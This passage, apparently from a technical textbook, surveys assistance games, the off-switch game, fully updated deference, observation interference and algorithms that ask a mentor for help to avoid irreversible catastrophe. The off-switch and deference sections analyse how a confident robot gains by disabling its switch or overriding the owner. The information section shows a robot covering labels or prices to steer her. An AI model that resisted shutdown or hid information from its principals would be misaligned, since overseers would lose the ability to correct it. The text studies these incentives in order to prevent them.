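| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

The modified update also works for a human who makes mistakes, as long as the probability of each action depends on how valuable it is to her. The algorithm then averages over her likely actions instead of taking the maximum. Larger problems still require approximation, because planning with a hidden state is hard even with few actions.

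### Teaching by acting, and reading actions as teaching

Suppose the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and both contain bread and meat. If she cooks as if she were alone, she may start with bread in either case, so the robot learns little about what she wants. In the optimal solution found by Malik and colleagues, she starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich, because she would have taken tomatoes if she had wanted soup.

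Her behavior is pedagogic, because she chooses actions partly to teach the robot. The robot's interpretation is pragmatic, because it considers why she chose one action over the others. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, combined this idea with the standard model of a noisily rational human. In a simulated kitchen with four recipes, they compared the resulting robot with one that assumes the human ignores its inferences. The table gives the share of attempts that ended in the right meal.

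| Simulated human | Ordinary inference | Pragmatic and pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Malik and colleagues tested simulated humans who teach the robot and others who do not. The human and robot made the right recipe over 90 percent of the time when the human taught, about 70 percent when she was rational but did not teach, and about 40 percent when she was not rational and did not teach. A pilot study suggested that real people do teach robots in this way, but Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

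A second difficulty is that several conventions can work equally well. Fisac and colleagues describe a human who can press a red or a blue button to request a red or a blue object. The colors can match or be reversed, as long as both players use the same convention. If they use different ones, the robot always brings the wrong object. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) studies a related case in which the human's actions tell the robot which of several slot-machine arms to pull. Treating her actions as a pure code can lead to optimal learning, but performance can be arbitrarily poor if the robot misreads the code.

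### When one round of reasoning is enough

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identify games where the robot can learn the goal from a single action. In their example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes, which we can call wide and tall, from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1.

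Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2, and the human places her block at the side. A literal robot assumes that she acts as though she were alone. She would always start at the side for the wide shape, and half the time for the tall one. The probability of the wide shape therefore rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The robot still considers the tall shape more likely and completes it. If she places her block on top instead, the robot is certain that she wants the tall shape and again completes it. So if she wants the wide shape, she cannot get the robot to build it. This happens whenever the initial probability of the wide shape is below one third, however reliable she is.

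A pragmatic robot assumes that the human has anticipated the literal robot's response. If she wanted the tall shape, she would place her block on top, because that would make the literal robot surer of her goal and less likely to make a mistake. The pragmatic robot therefore interprets a block at the side as a request for the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game if every goal has its own signal and signaling carries no penalty for the human. The time needed to compute this solution is proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

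Critics worry that pragmatic robots depend more heavily on a correct model of the human. The block example gives this worry some support. With the same starting probabilities, the average rewards are as follows.

| Human | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as though alone | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Signals her goal | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to the human's actions, so she has more control over the result even if the robot's model of her is inaccurate. In the example, she can always get the shape she wants from the pragmatic robot once she learns the signals. But the robot must also expect her to signal reliably. By their formulas, if the literal robot she anticipates is noisy with β = 1, a block at the side raises the probability of the wide shape to 0.71 for a human with β = 5, but only to 0.31 for one with β = 1. In the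 second case, even the pragmatic robot builds the tall shape.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

The players may also have to discover a convention by trial and error. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game with T rounds. In each round, the human observes her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike the robot in CIRL, the assistant sees this reward, though not what another response would have earned. They measure success by

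assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned).

Their algorithms use α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, and their average regret per round approaches zero or less. If the best pair of policies earns 0.9 per round, the players will earn at least about 0.57 per round in the long run.

Even small games have too many policy pairs to check. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion. The algorithms treat the assistant's policy as a menu that lists one response to each human action. The human picks the item that suits her current preference. A new item adds less to a menu that already has good items, a property called submodularity. For problems with this property, efficient algorithms can guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best value.

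Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every assistance game unless RP = NP. If RP = NP, a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe to be hard would have fast randomized algorithms. The limit applies to the worst case, so players may do much better in a particular game.

To coordinate, the human rarely changes her plan, and the assistant quickly learns the best response to each of her actions. Total regret then grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code for announcing new plans, total regret grows only as √T, and halving the bound takes 4 times as many rounds.

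These guarantees require the human to follow an algorithm too. They also assume that her sequence of preferences doesn't depend on what the assistant does, so they don't cover an assistant that changes what its user wants.

### An assistant that builds houses

Most experiments with assistance games have used a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A human and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Only the human sees the blueprint. Each player can move, place a block or break one, and there are over 20,000 possible actions. Both players earn 1 for each correct change to the building and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

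PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, produced an assistant that did almost nothing. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes were wrong, so it learned to avoid making any. Rewarding the assistant only for its own changes helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might earn more reward by preventing the human from acting.

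The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on it. A neural network takes the history of the game as input and predicts which type of block belongs in each cell and what the human will do next. A search algorithm uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and choose an action. The network also learns to estimate future reward and to imitate the search's choices. The table shows results with a simulated human on houses not used in training.

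| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The simulated human in this test imitated recordings of five people. Simulated humans trained this way predicted people's actions well but built more slowly than people did. Those that only maximized reward built too fast and were poor at predicting what people would do. The most useful model combined imitation with planning. After building alone for ten minutes, it had completed 75 percent of a house, compared with 80 percent for real people.

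Laidlaw and colleagues trained their final assistant with this combined model and tested it with real people. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with its help than when they built alone. If the assistant had built the walls too high and a participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

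This is the strongest evidence so far that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, but the conditions were favorable. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's expectations about possible goals were roughly right. Each goal was also a complete blueprint, so a program could check every block against it. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in a similar way, with a second model judging whether the assistant has completed the user's task. The second model's score would be a proxy reward and would have the same problems as other proxy rewards.

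### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act without asking her, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the robot off.

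Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is

incentive = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the value of deferring to her, and the second is the value of the robot's best choice without her.

Suppose U is 4 with probability 0.6 and −5 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4. A human who never errs allows the action only if it is worth 4, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, deferring is worth

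0.6 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 5 × e = 2.4 − 4.4e.

| Human's error rate | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.40 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 1.96 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| 45% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

If the human never errs, deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible, because she prevents the bad ones and allows the good ones. Deferring remains better until she errs about 45 percent of the time. At an error rate of 50 percent, her choice is unrelated to the utility U, so the robot gains nothing by waiting for it.

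Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a noisily rational human. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

incentive = σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × (probability that she overrides the robot's best guess).

The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the human's choice depends strongly on U. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the human's overrides were random. An autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty, and its passenger is unreliable, so it should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also notes that the robot can't always trust the human to be rational.

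In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty about the reward matched the evidence. When it was more uncertain than that, it deferred to the human more readily but made worse decisions. Its decisions suffered more when it had more actions to choose from.

### Deference fades as the robot learns

Suppose the human errs 10 percent of the time, and the robot gradually becomes more confident that its action is good.

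| Probability that the action is worth 4 | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.96 | 0.40 | 1.56 |
| 0.90 | 3.19 | 3.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 3.56 | 3.91 | −0.35 |

Once the robot is more than about 92 percent confident, it does better by bypassing the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human has limited rationality, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch.

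The problem of fully updated deference is a more general form of this objection. The robot has a reason to defer to the human only while her decision could reduce its uncertainty about what she wants. Once it has learned everything it can from her, it may still be unsure what she wants, but her decision gives it no new information. It then chooses whatever has the highest expected reward, even if she objects.

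The robot may also have better sources of information than the human's choice. Suppose it could disable the switch, read her diary, and learn for certain whether the action is worth 4 or −5. It would then expect to earn 2.4, compared with 1.96 from deferring to a human who errs 10 percent of the time. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human's choice is the only source of information about U, a limitation they acknowledge.

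One reply is that deference ends only when it no longer benefits the human. If the robot's 99 percent estimate is accurate, bypassing her earns her 0.35 more on average. She may also know facts about the world that the robot lacks, which would give it a reason to wait even if it knew her reward function exactly. Alternatively, designers could subtract a penalty from the robot's reward for disabling the switch. In the last row of the table, any penalty above 0.35 would deter the robot, but if the stakes were a hundred times higher, the penalty would have to exceed 35.

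### When the model leaves out the true reward

The first reply assumes that the robot's probabilities are sound. Suppose its designers never considered that the action could do harm, so the robot believes that U is either 4 or 1. It then expects acting to be good either way. If it also expects her to err 10 percent of the time, it values deferring only 90 percent as much as acting, so it disables the switch. If she reaches the switch first, the robot concludes that she made a mistake. Carey has objected that a robot in an assistance game may have no reason to accept correction if its prior is wrong.

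A missing feature can have the same effect. Hadfield-Menell, drawing on joint work with Milli and others, considers a robot that receives orders and infers the preferences behind them. The robot can improve on the human's decisions only if it sometimes disobeys her. But if its model omits something she cares about, it will make bad choices with positive probability, however long it learns.

Suppose a robot carries boxes by a short route or a long one. On one day in ten, a vase stands on the short route, and the owner orders the long one. The robot's model includes travel time but not vases. The robot sees that she orders the short route 90 percent of the time, concludes that she wants to save time, and treats her other orders as mistakes. The next time she orders the long route because of the vase, the robot takes the short one. After a thousand days of such orders, it is only more confident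 that she wants to save time.

Designers can respond by including more features than they expect to need. The robot then needs more data, but it could discover that the detours coincide with the vase. It could also become cautious when its model explains the owner's behavior poorly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that a robot would typically lose confidence and not act if it saw an action that was unlikely under every possible goal. This wouldn't help on the first vase day, because an occasional mistaken order is quite likely under the robot's model. A robot that simply obeyed every order would avoid the vase, but it couldn't correct the owner's real mistakes.

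### Reasons to hide information

In CIRL, both players see the whole state of the world. Emmons and co-authors object that if each player sees only part of it, either may have a reason to hide information from the other. When the robot hides information by changing what the human can see, this is called observation interference.

Suppose a noisily rational owner with β = 1 chooses between her usual cleaner and water, which is worth 0. The cleaner is worth 9 if the batch is good and 1 if it is weak, with equal probability. If she doesn't know the batch's quality, the cleaner is worth 5 on average, and she chooses it 99.3 percent of the time, for an expected reward of 4.97. If she can read the label and learn the quality, she almost always chooses a good batch but chooses a weak one only 73 percent of the time, which lowers her expected reward to 4.87. A robot that maximizes her expected reward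 would therefore cover the label.

The robot may also hide information to learn what she likes. Suppose she values either lemon or pine soap 2 more than the other, and the robot considers both possibilities equally likely. Today lemon is cheaper by 3, so she will buy it either way and the robot will learn nothing about her preference. If the robot covers the prices, she buys the soap she prefers. Half the time this is pine, which leaves her 1 worse off, so the expected loss is 0.5. But the robot now knows which soap to order whenever the prices are equal. Without that knowledge, it would choose wrongly half the time and lose 2 each time, an average of 1 per order, so covering the prices is worthwhile if it expects at least one such order.

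The owner can have a similar reason to hide things from the robot. If the robot treats every purchase as evidence of her own taste, she may be better off hiding the pine soap she buys for a neighbor.

Better communication removes some of these incentives. The robot could ask which soap she prefers instead of covering the prices, and she could explain that the pine soap is for her neighbor. If she knew the robot was learning from her purchases, she could buy pine today despite the price, giving up 1 to teach it her preference. The incentive to hide the cleaner's label is harder to remove, because the robot hides it to prevent her from making a mistake. The robot could recommend the cleaner and leave the label visible, but if she still made mistakes, it would expect a small gain from covering the label. It would also cover the label if it wrongly believed a weak batch was harmless, and she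 would then lose the information she needed to overrule it.

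## Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

In the assistance games of the last section, a robot that guesses wrong loses some reward and can do better next time. But some mistakes can't be made up for later, such as the cleaning robot burning the house down. An agent that could make such mistakes has to learn which actions to avoid without trying them, and one way to do so is to ask somebody.

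### Why ordinary guarantees assume that errors are recoverable

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two actions. In one world, action a earns 1 per round, while taking action b even once moves the agent permanently to a state that earns 0, which Kosoy calls a trap. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. Like the earlier agent that faced two opposite rewards, an agent that doesn't know which world it is in must expect to lose at least half of the available reward in one of them. More rounds don't help, because the agent can't undo a wrong first action.

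Most guarantees for learning algorithms avoid this problem by assumption. Some assume that the agent returns to the start after every episode. Others, such as the convergence result of Parisi and colleagues, assume that it can reach any state from any other. A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to compare the agent only with what it could still achieve from its current state. An agent in a trap then has no regret, since all its actions are now equally good.

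Under these assumptions, an algorithm can safely try everything. Kosoy points out that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not in surgery or on a spacecraft, where no simulator reproduces everything that matters.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build the danger into the payoff. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input x and chooses an action y. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, provided that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of its payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout:

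μ(x₁, y₁) × μ(x₂, y₂) × … × μ(x_T, y_T).

Small risks add up. Over 1,000 rounds, a payoff of 0.999 per round gives a 37 percent chance of survival, and a payoff of 0.9999 gives a 90 percent chance.

The agent never observes its payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Instead, the agent can query a mentor, who has a fixed policy. The mentor shows the action that this policy takes for the current input, and the agent receives the payoff of that action. Regret in this model compares the agent with the mentor instead of the best possible policy:

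regret = log(mentor's chance of survival) − log(agent's chance of survival).

If the mentor's payoff is 0.9999 and the agent's is 0.999, the regret over 1,000 rounds is 0.9.

When mistakes are irreversible, the usual requirement in learning theory, that average regret per round approach zero, is far too weak. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent adds a 1/√T risk of catastrophe in each of T planned rounds. This risk approaches zero as T grows, but with 10,000 rounds it is 1 percent per round, and the agent has practically no chance of surviving them all. Even an added risk of 1/T per round leaves only a 37 percent chance. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to approach zero as T grows. They also require the share of rounds with a query to the mentor to approach zero, so that the agent becomes self-sufficient.

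### Why asking rarely is not safe in general

The paper's first theorem shows that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, then in the worst case the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would.

The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other is safe at the edges but slightly risky in the middle. A coin toss decides which action is the safe one in each section, so a query in one section gives no information about the others. The agent has to guess in sections where it has never asked, and is wrong about half the time.

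The number of sections must lie between the number of queries and the number of rounds. If there were too few sections, the agent could ask about each one, and if there were as many sections as rounds, the risk in each would be so small that even an agent that was always wrong would often survive. The proof sets the number of sections to roughly the square root of the product of the number of queries and the number of rounds.

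Suppose the agent makes 1,000 queries in a million rounds. There are then about 31,600 sections, and if risk changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, no single action has a risk above 1 in 63,000. The agent still has only about a 2 percent chance of surviving every round. With 10,000 queries in 100 million rounds, that chance falls to about 4 in a million.

### What makes the problem solvable

In this construction, the mentor's policy becomes more complicated as the number of rounds grows, and no pattern connects its parts. The positive theorem excludes such policies by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that is learnable in one of two senses.

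The first is a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing each input after seeing the learner's earlier answers. The second is a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. In the second case, the inputs must also be *smooth*, meaning the adversary can choose only the distribution each input is drawn from, and that distribution can't concentrate too heavily on a few inputs.

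Suppose a doctor operates on every spot above a certain size. The class of such cutoff rules has a VC dimension of 1, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite, since an adversary can always present a spot whose size is in the range where the cutoff might still lie.

The theorem also assumes *local generalization*, which means that an action the mentor chose for a similar input is almost as safe as the mentor's action for the current one. If π is the mentor's policy, then for any two inputs x and x′,

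|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′,

where L is a constant that the agent doesn't need to know. If a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe to ignore, a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place probably is too.

Without local generalization, any departure from the mentor's action could be catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent making few queries then cannot avoid catastrophe, even with smooth inputs and very simple policies. In their example, the mentor acts differently in just one small section of the input space, and the agent will probably make a mistake there before finding it.

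### How the agent decides when to ask

The algorithm combines a standard learning method, Hedge, with a test for unfamiliar inputs:

1. The agent replaces the policy class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and gives each the same weight.
2. In each round, it queries the mentor with a fixed probability. It then reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
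3. If it doesn't query, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and considers the action that this policy proposes.
4. It looks for a similar recorded input for which the mentor chose the same action. If there is none within a set distance r, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and records it.
5. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

Hedge limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the familiarity test limits the added risk of each departure to L × r. The total added risk is therefore at most L × r times the number of departures. A smaller r makes each departure safer but requires more queries.

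If n numbers describe each input, then with the best choice of r, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on total regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). When n = 1, running for a thousand times as many rounds reduces the bound on total regret to a tenth of its value and the bound on the share of rounds with a query to about a third.

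A second algorithm in the paper handles cutoff rules even if an adversary picks the inputs. It divides the range of inputs into small intervals, asks for help once in each, and splits an interval in half after using it many times. Only intervals that contain the cutoff can lead to mistakes. For inputs between 0 and 1, with L = 1, the paper's bounds give the following results.

| Rounds | Share of rounds with a query, at most | Added chance of catastrophe, at most |
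|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 100 million | 5% | 0.04 percentage points |

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may accomplish nothing else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach to MDPs in which some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's if the two were to start in the same state and act separately for T steps. If the mentor goes to a "heaven" that gives a reward of 1 per step and the agent goes to a "hell" that gives 0, the agent's regret is almost T, however well it behaves there.

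The proof has three stages. The first takes an ordinary learner that sees the correct action in every round and turns it into one that sees this action only in randomly chosen rounds. The second adds the familiarity test, which makes the learner avoid catastrophe. The third shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier model also has low regret in the MDP, so the algorithm needs no further change.

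To show this, the paper splits regret into two parts. The first compares the states the agent reaches with those the mentor reaches, assuming the mentor's actions in both. The second compares the agent's actions with the mentor's in the states the agent reaches. For the first part, the proof defines the payoffs in terms of the probabilities of moving between states, so that the earlier guarantee keeps the agent's chance of being in any set of states close to the mentor's. MDP regret is then at most T + 1 times the catastrophe regret. If the catastrophe regret over a million steps is 0.001, the agent earns at most about 1,000 less than the mentor, out of a possible million.

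The agent doesn't observe any rewards in this model either. It learns only what the mentor does, whereas agents that accept a penalty to observe a reward do so to learn what is valuable. Its behavior can't depend on payoffs it never sees, so a single way of behaving satisfies the catastrophe guarantee for every payoff function that meets the similarity assumption. The third stage of the proof relies on this. In the final theorem, the similarity assumption applies only to how the environment changes, so the reward function can take any form.

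An agent that isn't told the reward function can act well, but only as well as its mentor. If the mentor earns 0.6 per step where 0.9 is possible, the guarantee allows the agent to fall 0.3 short on every step forever. The agent also copies the mentor's mistakes, because it can't recognize them without an estimate of the reward.

### Delegating to an advisor and doing better

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can let an advisor choose an action, but it observes the reward itself. The advisor must be *sane*, meaning it never takes an action that leads to a trap and, in every state, has at least a small fixed probability of taking the best long-term action.

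The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. At regular intervals, it draws one at random, as in Thompson sampling, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action is safe. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does.

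Kosoy's agent can do much better than its advisor. In a bandit without traps, an advisor that picks arms at random counts as sane. An agent that always delegated would do as badly as this advisor, but Kosoy's agent learns from the rewards which arm is best. If the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on average regret falls to a tenth and the bound on the number of delegations grows about tenfold. But both bounds grow with the number of hypotheses, by a factor of about 1,000 for 100 hypotheses, and the theorem covers only finitely many states. Plaut and colleagues' methods allow infinitely many states and need no list of possible environments.

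In an earlier version of the idea, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the advisor knows the reward function, which makes the setting a special case of an assistance game. Its guarantee required an advisor whose most likely action was always the best one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* explains that letting the agent see the reward made it possible to weaken this requirement. An agent that sees the reward no longer has to rely on its advisor to know what is best, and needs the advisor mainly to keep it out of traps.

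### Can the agent tell what is similar?

Suppose the cleaning robot has learned that its mentor uses an acid on ceramic tiles, and it now faces a marble floor that looks almost the same. The floor counts as familiar by the robot's measure of distance, so the robot doesn't ask for help, and the acid ruins the marble. Local generalization still holds if L is large enough. But if the two floors are 0.01 apart and the risk rises from 0 to 1 between them, L must be at least 100, and the bound on regret is then 100 times higher than with L = 1.

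Plaut and colleagues reply that a good encoding of the situation would place the two floors far apart. The agent only needs to find the distance to the nearest relevant input it has asked about, and it can do this without knowing the encoding. They acknowledge that their algorithm has to compute this distance perfectly, which is like requiring a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Building such a detector remains a major open problem.

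A more detailed encoding could distinguish the floors, but it would also make familiar situations rarer. The next table shows how often the algorithms query at random over a million rounds. It does not include the additional queries they make about unfamiliar inputs.

| Numbers describing each input | First algorithm | Later algorithm for MDPs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

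With ten numbers per input, the later algorithm would need 10²² rounds to bring random queries down to 10 percent. A camera image consists of thousands of numbers, so at these rates an agent couldn't realistically become self-sufficient without a much more compact description of its input. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that an initial set of recorded data could reduce the number of queries considerably.

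### Is the mentor safe and available?

The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it is weaker when the mentor is less safe. For a mentor to have a 90 percent chance of surviving a million rounds, its risk per round must be about one in ten million. The agent's regret relative to the mentor approaches zero only as the number of rounds grows, but a mentor with any fixed risk per round is less likely to survive more rounds. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, perhaps nobody should pursue the application.

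Kosoy's requirement is stricter in one respect, because the advisor must never take an action that leads to a trap. The agent treats any action the advisor might take as safe, so a single exception can undermine the guarantee.

Both approaches also assume that the helper responds before the agent has to act and follows the same policy throughout. But a backup driver may drive worse after an hour of not watching the road. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, neither agent weighs the human's answer against its own estimate before deferring, so it follows a tired helper as readily as an alert one.

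Recent work relaxes some of these assumptions for ordinary losses. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies an agent that learns to correct experts' answers while deciding which answers are worth requesting, when some experts may be unavailable at times. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that labels each input by calling an expert, which carries a penalty, or by guessing without feedback. In both settings, the agent can make up for a bad answer by doing well later.

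Plaut and colleagues suggest that agents without a mentor could learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. For example, someone who recovers from serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards. Their current model can't represent this, because the agent's only feedback is the mentor's answers.
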